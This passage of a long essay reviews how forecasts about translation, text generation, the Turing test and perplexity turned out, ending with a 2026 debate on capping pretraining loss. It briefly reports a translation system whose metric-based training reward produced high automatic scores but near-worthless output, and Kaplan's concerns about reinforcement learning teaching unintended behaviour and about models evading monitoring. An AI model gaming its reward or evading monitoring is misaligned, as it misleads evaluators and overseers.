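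He was right about the captioning systems of 2017. Their decoders had learned only to write captions and had no way to take a question as input. Other networks of the time did answer questions about pictures, but mostly with a word or two about something visible.

Current multimodal models answer all of these questions easily. They can also usually tell from the sky in the photograph whether it is a good day for a game. The decoder is now a large language model trained on a lot of text about discs, parks and babies, and it takes the picture as an additional input. Brooks's example therefore became outdated fairly quickly.

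His warning about the inference has held up better. GPT-6 Astra can explain the rules of a Frisbee match, but counting is its weakest visual skill, whereas a person who can explain the rules can certainly count the players. The gaps in what machines can do are now in places where observers are even less likely to look.

### Google in 2016 and Microsoft in 2018

Translation followed a similar course, with better experiments. The first neural translators encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before writing any output, which made them worse at translating long sentences. Researchers solved this with attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word, and the decoder calculates how much weight to give each list before it writes each new word. When writing a verb, for example, it can give most of the weight to the verb in the original.

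Google put a neural translation system into service in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues reported scores from bilingual raters on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, Google's old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system had closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators, and between 58% and 87% across the six translation directions tested. The team described this as bridging the gap, and noted that the sentences were simple and that raters saw them in isolation.

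In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system's translations of Chinese news into English were at parity with those of professional translators and significantly better than those of crowd workers. The texts came from the 2017 contest of WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. The raters, who were bilingual crowd workers, compared each English sentence with its Chinese source and scored it out of 100. Microsoft also published the translations, so other researchers could repeat the comparison and change one condition at a time.

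### Whole articles, expert raters and original Chinese

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk did so within months, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They hired professional translators to judge whether the human translation or Microsoft's was better. The raters sometimes saw a single sentence and sometimes the whole article.

| Question and material | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
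|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate? Single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| More accurate? Whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Better English? Single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Better English? Whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When raters judged single sentences for accuracy, the machine's lead was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When the same kind of rater judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin. Many errors appear only in context. If a translation gives a company one name in the second paragraph and another in the fifth, each sentence is fine when read alone. Chinese also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to check earlier sentences to choose between "he" and "she". Microsoft's system couldn't do this because it translated one sentence at a time.

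The second row of the table settles the question of parity only for articles. The third row is a problem for the parity claim even on its own terms, because professionals preferred the human English in single sentences too. Hassan's raters had not scored fluency separately.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho and colleagues, found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were first written in English and then translated into Chinese for the WMT test. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep the structure of the original, so translating it back into English is easier than translating text first written in Chinese. On the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators who rated the translations also agreed with one another more often than non-experts did, and they separated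 human from machine translations more clearly.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) combined the two lines of criticism. It found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's, and attributed the finding of parity to the evaluation's design. It recommended using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, asking about fluency as well as accuracy, and testing only on texts in their original language.

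Microsoft's numbers were correct. By its own statistical rule, crowd workers who read single sentences could not tell its system's translations from a professional's. A difference was hardest to see in this setting, but the design was the usual one at the time.

The same dispute followed WMT's 2019 contest, which led to claims of parity or better for English to German, English to Russian and German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) tested these claims again with more context and more proficient raters, and upheld only one result, parity for English to German.

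### Experts who mark every error

Raters can score a translation out of 100 without identifying its errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag, George Foster and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark each error, with the full document in view. A major error usually added five penalty points and a minor error one, so lower totals are better. They used this method to evaluate leading systems from WMT's 2020 contest. For English to German, two human translations had average penalties of 0.75 and 0.91 per sentence, while the best system had 2.02. For Chinese to English, the human translations had 3.43 and 3.62, and the best system had 5.03.

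In the contest's official ratings, some of the same systems had finished ahead of a professional translator, probably because free translations look wrong to raters with little training. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) again found that crowd workers mark down human translations that depart from the reference and favour literal machine ones. WMT has since switched to using professional translators as raters and showing them the source text.

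Under these stricter conditions people kept their lead for about three more years. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports where the human translation ranked in WMT contests in which experts marked errors. In 2022 and 2023 it came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three. It ranked second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two human translators for English to German ranked sixth and ninth. Experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair, so being better than the human translation can be a high or a low standard.

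Human translators did better across the 2024 contest as a whole. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) placed human translations in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs, though they considered the best English-to-Spanish systems close to flawless.

### Language by language in 2025

The 2025 contest was designed to be harder. A program picked out difficult news, speech and social media posts, and raters judged the half of this material on which the systems disagreed most. For most languages, they marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for 12 language pairs from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

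| Translation | Human translator | Best machine | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 40 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 3 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 1 |
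| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 39 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 6 |

Human translators also came first for Japanese to Chinese and tied with two machines for English to Korean. Both of these pairs were scored on another scale. The best machine beat the human translator in nine of 15 pairs, counting English to Maasai, where it finished just ahead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself matched or beat the human translation in ten.

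The Maasai result is not evidence of parity. The human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and the machine 9.8, and the raters hardly agreed, so something was wrong with the translations, the ratings or both. The Czech-to-German and English-to-Czech results each depend on a single rater. The Chinese result is much more solid, with 39 raters and a lead of six points.

The amount of training text does not fully explain where the machines trailed. It probably explains their deficit in Icelandic and Estonian, which have few speakers and therefore little text to learn from. But they also trailed in Japanese, one of the best-documented languages in the world, and Gemini was ahead in Bhojpuri, a north Indian language with little written material.

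The human translators were professionals, but nobody had revised their work as a publisher would. Kocmi and colleagues note this and add that raters may simply have preferred certain words or styles. They were also surprised that fiction got the highest marks. The stories had not been selected for difficulty, and a rater looking for errors may give full marks to a correct but lifeless page.

### When programs mark the work of programs

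Automatic scores have improved greatly since BLEU. The usual ones are now neural networks trained on human ratings, and some need no reference translation. They still cannot replace human judges for ranking the best systems. In 2025 the automatic ranking put one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in every language pair but one. Human raters gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 out of 100, and gave a person's 78.5. Its developers had used two automatic scores as the reward in training, which probably explains the discrepancy.

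While preparing for the 2026 contest, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) had seven models translate the same documents and used automatic scores to pick the best version of each. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 selected translations were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in Russian. The Russian was fluent and had the right meaning, and the scoring networks did not account for the language of the text.

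The two kinds of judge also disagreed about human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked best, at 1.3. Either the corrected versions were more polished, or the language model ranked text higher for staying close to the source's structure.

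Human ratings support the second explanation. When Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results from the contest's published ratings, translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. Corrected machine translation came eighth with passages weighted equally and second with documents weighted equally. Raters marked more errors per passage in the translations from scratch than in the corrected ones (1.22 against 0.81), but slightly fewer serious errors (0.30 against 0.36).

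Ranking first overstates the human translators' lead, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis and raters did not score every entry on the same passages. Kanojia and colleagues compared their own entry with both people and machines on shared passages, which allows a rough correction. Their entry was 5.7 points behind the people who translated from scratch and, in the same six language pairs, about 5.3 points behind the average of six strong machine entries. By this estimate, people and the best machines were practically level in 2026. If every document counts equally, the gaps are 11.3 and about 9 points, so people lead by two or three points.

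Each spoken document counts as a single long passage. People scored 83.4 on speech, where the text was an automatic transcript of a video, and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. These figures are not exactly comparable because the language pairs differ, but a translator who watches the video can correct a word the transcript got wrong before translating it.

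Jokes and allusions are another weak point. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examined film lines that viewers quote as memes. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated them poorly, while a rater who did not know which translations were which gave the approved human versions top marks. In one film, a character sneers at a bad cook with a word that literally means "Culinarian!" The approved translation is "Some cook you are!" GPT-5.2 offered "You helpless oaf!", which is fluent and rude but loses the sarcasm.

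## Open-ended writing and conversation: from low perplexity to prose people cannot tell apart

Unlike a translation, a story or a chat has no original to check it against, so researchers ask people to judge machine prose. Some ask readers whether a person wrote the text, and others ask which of two texts they prefer. The answers can differ, and neither shows whether the machine's text is as good as a person's, because readers can enjoy a news report full of invented names and believe a person wrote it.

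In his 2016 review, Shakirov proposed judging progress by perplexity, which can be measured without human readers. He argued that a network with low enough perplexity would produce coherent stories and show common sense, and he took about 12 per word as a rough lower limit for people.

### How well people predict the next word

The 12 comes from Claude Shannon's guessing experiment of 1951. A person guessed a text letter by letter, trying again after each wrong guess, and Shannon counted the guesses. If q₁ is the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on, the information per letter lies between two sums:

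lower bound = Σ i × (q_i − q_(i+1)) × log₂ i

upper bound = −Σ q_i × log₂ q_i

Suppose a person guesses 80% of the letters correctly on the first try and the rest on the second. The bounds are then 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter. They differ because counting guesses does not measure how sure the person was. Someone who was 80% sure of every letter would produce these counts, and the text would carry 0.72 bits per letter for them. The counts would be the same for someone who was certain of 60% of the letters and saw two equally likely options for each of the rest, but the text would then carry only 0.40 bits per letter.

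Shakirov converted only the lower bound, which corresponds to the second kind of guesser, who always knows exactly when to be unsure. Converting bits per character to perplexity per word magnifies any error. If the bound had been 0.1 bits per character higher, his perplexity would have been 17.3 instead of 11.8. Shannon's passages also came from a single book and had no punctuation, so they are a poor guide to web pages or news.

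An estimate of 12 for human perplexity also appeared in a widely cited 2020 presentation. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a 2017 experiment in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The 2017 team drew a curve through the ratings and perplexities of several language models, the best of them a small LSTM, and extended it far beyond those models to the rating human sentences got. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the estimate and measured people's performance directly.

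In their first experiment, 60 people read random web texts and guessed the next token, the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts. They saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 got 56% right on the same texts, and even a model with 125 million weights, very small for the time, scored higher than every person. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap shrank considerably when the team counted only whole words, so part of the models' lead may have come from being trained on text split into the same pieces.

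Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. The team instead showed 54 people a text and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that a small version of GPT-2 had proposed. The players chose one of 11 levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%. If r(x) is how many times likelier a person finds token x than the real token, then

person's probability for the real token = 1 / (sum of r(x) over all tokens)

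and a sample of tokens is enough for an estimate of the sum. By this method people had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, so the experiment probably makes them look worse at language than they are. It cannot supply an exact human perplexity to replace the 12, but it is reasonable evidence that the true figure is high.

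Machines had therefore overtaken people at predicting the next word by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Even the smallest GPT-2 had reached human-level perplexity, yet it clearly wrote worse than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to all the plausible ones. After "The suspect, 34-year-old", for example, a journalist writes the name in the police report, but a predictor benefits from knowing how common every surname is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner.

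### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the news articles

The design behind GPT-2 was the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). An LSTM has to squeeze everything it has read into one list of numbers. A transformer keeps a separate list for every word and uses attention, the method that had improved translation, to connect the words of a text with one another. For each word i it computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each a list of d numbers. Then

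weight of word j for word i = e^(q_i · k_j / √d), divided by the same expression summed over all j

new list for word i = sum over j of weight × v_j

When the text mentions a castle and, 300 words later, "its towers", the query for "its" can match the key for "castle" directly, so the network doesn't have to preserve that information through 300 updates of a memory cell. During training, the network can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors. Developers could therefore train much larger networks on much more text.

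GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in its largest version and was trained on eight million web pages. In OpenAI's best-known demonstration, it continued two sentences about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story of several paragraphs. The story included a named biologist who appeared throughout, gave quotations and speculated about the animals' origin. It also wrongly called the unicorns "four-horned". OpenAI picked this sample from ten attempts.

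GPT-2 wrote far better stories than the 2016 combination of LSTMs, but its perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark was much worse, at 42 compared with 23.7. Some of the difference arose because GPT-2 had not trained on that benchmark's sentences. The benchmark also shuffles its sentences, so it cannot measure whether a model keeps a character, such as the biologist, in a story from one sentence to the next. Shakirov had drawn part of his forecast from this benchmark, and a forecaster who followed its scores would have missed the improvement in writing.

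In 2020 OpenAI followed with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues, tested whether readers could tell its news articles from real ones. The team gave GPT-3 the headlines and subheadings of 25 news articles and had it write about 200 words for each. Some 80 Americans then read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each. They were right 52% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. Readers were right 86% of the time when the generated articles came from a small model that the team had deliberately made worse, so they were evidently trying.

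Shakirov expected common sense and reasonable stories to come with a perplexity somewhere around or below 10. GPT-3's perplexity was about twice that, at 20.5 per word on a standard collection of old newspaper text, though perplexities on different texts are only roughly comparable. It could still write short news articles that readers could not tell from human-written ones, but it did so four years later than he thought likely.

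The readers judged only the writing. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline, so it made up the details. An editor therefore could not have printed its most successful article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, even though only 12% of readers identified it as machine-written.

### Training on what people prefer

GPT-3 continued texts, and a question often continues with more questions. To make it answer, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI added two further kinds of training, which they described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first had people write good answers to thousands of requests and trained the model to imitate them. Then they had people rank several of the model's own answers, and trained a second network to give each answer a score r that matches the rankings:

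probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is the Elo formula again, applied to answers instead of players. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

People who compared the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The larger network was surely better at predicting ordinary text, but the smaller one was better at doing what people asked, which perplexity does not measure. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, used the same kind of training on a successor of GPT-3. It was the first of these systems that large numbers of people talked to.

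### From a boy in Odessa to GPT-4.5

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of conversation. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, points out that this figure was a forecast, not the pass mark for the test.

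In June 2014, a year before Vinyals and Le's subtitle chatbot, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the 30 judges in a contest at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The organisers, from the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. The chatbot presented itself as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who spoke English as a foreign language, so judges could put a wrong or evasive answer down to his age or his English. Its success owed more to this persona than to any advance in language generation.

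Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They used Turing's three-party arrangement, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine side by side, and gave each judge five minutes. The judges were students and paid online participants, who played about a thousand games. Since one of the two partners is always human, judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human in half the games.

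| Machine | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this instruction, Llama's result was close enough to 50% to count as a tie. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it was not indistinguishable from a person, because the judges were noticing a difference between the two and misreading it.

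The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, it was the first in which people using Turing's method judged models to be human as often as actual humans. Jones included "fallibility" among the traits that the models could exhibit with the right prompt. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also links the result to the instruction to adopt a personality. The judges did not reward ability, since GPT-4o, which could write essays and programs, did no better when it was not told to adopt a personality than a program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

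*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found something similar with social media-style group discussions. Participants had more trouble picking out the human discussion when the other came from Llama 3 70B than when it came from GPT-4o, the stronger model on most tests of ability. Discussion length made no significant difference.

Judges have done better in other formats. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of those against a machine. In an earlier two-party test by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a person in at most 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. So machines have reached parity in five minutes of small talk, if they are given a suitable character to play. A judge with an hour, or one who knew the person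 being imitated, would have much more evidence.

### Poems that readers liked better

In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh tested whether readers can recognise machine-written poems and whether they like them. They took poems by ten poets writing in English, from Chaucer to a living American, and had ChatGPT write poems in each poet's style. They used the first poems it produced, without selecting the best. Each of 1,634 participants read five real and five generated poems for one poet. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was human or generated 46.6% of the time, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. The five poems that readers were least likely to think human were all by real poets.

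In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and beauty. They rated the generated poems higher overall than the human-written ones. But they rated any poem lower when told that a machine had written it, so they did not knowingly prefer machine poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the generated poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human-written poems for a machine's incoherence.

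Few of the participants read much poetry. Someone who reads T. S. Eliot for pleasure does not mind having to read a line three times. The study is good evidence that casual readers prefer ChatGPT's poems at first sight, but that preference is weak evidence that the poems are as good as those by human poets.

### Expert and lay readers of literary prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same texts to experts and ordinary readers. The 28 experts had trained in leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The experts and 516 other readers with college degrees then compared human and machine passages without knowing which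 was which. No expert judged their own passages.

In half of the study, the models worked from instructions and a few examples. In the other half, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| Readers and question | Instructions only | After training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
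| Experts: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written? | 57% | 70% |

The left-hand percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that a reader picks the machine's passage by the odds that a reader picks the human's. Because readers choose between two passages, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of picking the machine's. For the experts' verdict on quality, the ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as an eightfold preference for human writing. Its square root is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 mean the experts chose the machine 27% of the time. The same calculation reproduces the percentages the paper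 gives for the trained model.

When the model was given only instructions, experts recognized the machine's prose and disliked it, while other readers slightly preferred it to the human writing. The experts agreed with one another moderately well, but the other readers hardly agreed at all, so their overall preference is an average of very different tastes.

After the extra training, the experts modestly preferred the machine's writing on quality, with a plausible range of 52% to 63%. A commercial detector recognised 97% of the passages written from instructions but only 3% of those from the trained model. Chakrabarty and colleagues name clichés as an important part of what the training changed, but by their own analysis, clichés and similar features account for only about a sixth of the experts' dislike of detectable text.

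This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word in one author's books. In 2016, Shakirov expected that developers would be able to adjust a conversational model to imitate a particular person's style and opinions, and he was right about style. Lowering perplexity on an author's books does bring the generated prose closer to that author's style. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating a book's worth of text was only $81 per author.

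The human writers were also imitating other authors, so the study compared the machine's version of Han Kang with human imitations of her, not with her own writing. The machine matched or beat trained writers at short pastiche. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the passages short partly because models of the time could not maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help, though the researchers expected that to change.

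### Sameness and invention

Judging texts one at a time can't show how similar they are to each other. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2023) reports that argumentative essays became significantly more alike when people wrote them with help from a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, but not when they used the original GPT-3. A model that has learned which answer most people like will tend to give that answer to everybody. The novelist Vauhini Vara, quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues, called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Those qualities may please someone reading one story, but they will not please a magazine editor reading 200 submissions that share them.

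Low perplexity does not prevent factual errors. *TruthfulQA* (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you break a mirror. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that is better at predicting web text is also better at predicting the misconceptions people hold. OpenAI reported in 2023 that after pretraining on next-word prediction, GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than its predecessor, and that the large gains came from later training on human feedback.

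*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why even a good predictor invents facts. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has learned to predict that text well should still get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong when it answers. It has learned to put a date there, and a plausible date is a good prediction even when it is wrong. The model can avoid the mistake by saying it does not know, but the usual tests give no marks for that.

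### Perplexity as a yardstick in 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki revived the idea that perplexity measures ability, using far better data. He published the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards before each step up, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

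overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The test text is OpenAI's own computer code, which is much more predictable than prose. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5, 2.1 and about 2.

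Small differences in loss add up over a text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes each actual token 16% more probable on average, which multiplies the probability of a 100-token passage by e^15, or about three million.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from the first Claude of 2023 to three unreleased models, and the last of these, from November 2026, has a markedly lower loss and a much higher ability score than any model Anthropic has released. But Kaplan saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

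The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the scores, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese column by 极客慢生活, gives the losses.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
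| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at prediction, but their ability scores span 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was stronger. GPT-4.5 also did very well at imitating people in Jones and Bergen's test. Prediction may matter more for sounding like a person than for solving problems, but that test did not include o1 or o3.

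Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to do things nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for that stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would track loss together with finished models' abilities, including their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

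In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures, but his reading of them supports Kaplan's main point. Pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, except GPT-4.5, came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3. He also warned that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens.

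The curve also doesn't show which abilities a given loss will bring. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. The 0.76 for mathematics was observed after the fact, and Pachocki's window for the next abilities is a forecast, like Shakirov's "well below 10". *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by the Apple researchers Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss as an intermediate step. It reports that a simple power law extrapolated better than earlier methods. The approach works for tests that already exist and for a fixed ratio of training text to network size.

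Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. He measured how fast open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity improved over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text and mixed training data. On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, and it could be too low if there were a cap, because developers could then improve models only in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

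## How the forecasts turned out

In May and June 2016, around the time Shakirov published his extrapolations, a team from the research project AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale asked specialists when machines would match people at particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Those who replied and those who did not were similar in seniority, citations and country.

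Each respondent judged a few of the 32 milestones, so each forecast is based on only 24 to 52 opinions. The table gives the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

| Milestone, shortened | Forecast | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech with varied accents in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Whisper matched or beat listeners in noise in a 2024 test; few tests cover accents |
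| Translate most texts between popular languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Machines beat professionals in nine of 15 language pairs in 2025 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top mark in a simulated US history exam in 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Write a story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Not yet due |
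| Equal the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025; the best student had 90 |

The speech forecast was about right, at least for noise. The translation forecast was probably a little late, because it only required machines to match an amateur, which is easier than matching the professionals in the 2025 contest. Machines wrote the essay about three years earlier than forecast and achieved the Putnam result 25 years earlier. Respondents did best on speech and translation, where they could extrapolate from falling error rates. Machines had made little progress in competition mathematics, and respondents apparently took that as a sign that the rest would take a long time. They expected machines to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in 2059, but OpenAI's models were already producing groundbreaking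 mathematics in 2026.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the date was 2060. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), put it at 2047. That survey drew on more conferences, but ChatGPT had also come out since the previous one. Because the date moved by 13 years in a single year, after moving by only one in the previous six, the experts seem to have been reacting to a product they could try rather than to measured trends.

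### When a milestone counts as met

The survey asked when a task would be feasible, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines as meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be met without anyone having built the system, and repeated failures by small teams don't prove that it hasn't been met.

The wording of individual milestones also makes some forecasts hard to judge. In November 2025 a machine-made country song, "Walk My Walk", led Billboard's chart of country downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough. Whether such a song is good enough for the Top 40 depends partly on radio stations and marketing. The essay had to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 looked for copied passages, and a language model passes those easily. Many schools now use software that looks for machine-written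 text instead, like the detector that worked well on models without extra training in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. A strict reader could mark the essay forecast true if "plagiarism detector" means the older kind of software and false if it means the newer kind.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents were asked when an event would reach a given probability, and the other half were asked how probable it would be by a given year. The median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task in 40 years, while the median respondent in the second group put the chance at 30% over the same period. The answer rose from 40 years to 90 when the question was about all occupations and followed a series about particular jobs, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The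 way a question is asked therefore makes a date from such a survey uncertain by decades, apart from any doubt about whether the experts know the answer.

### Brundage marks himself wrong

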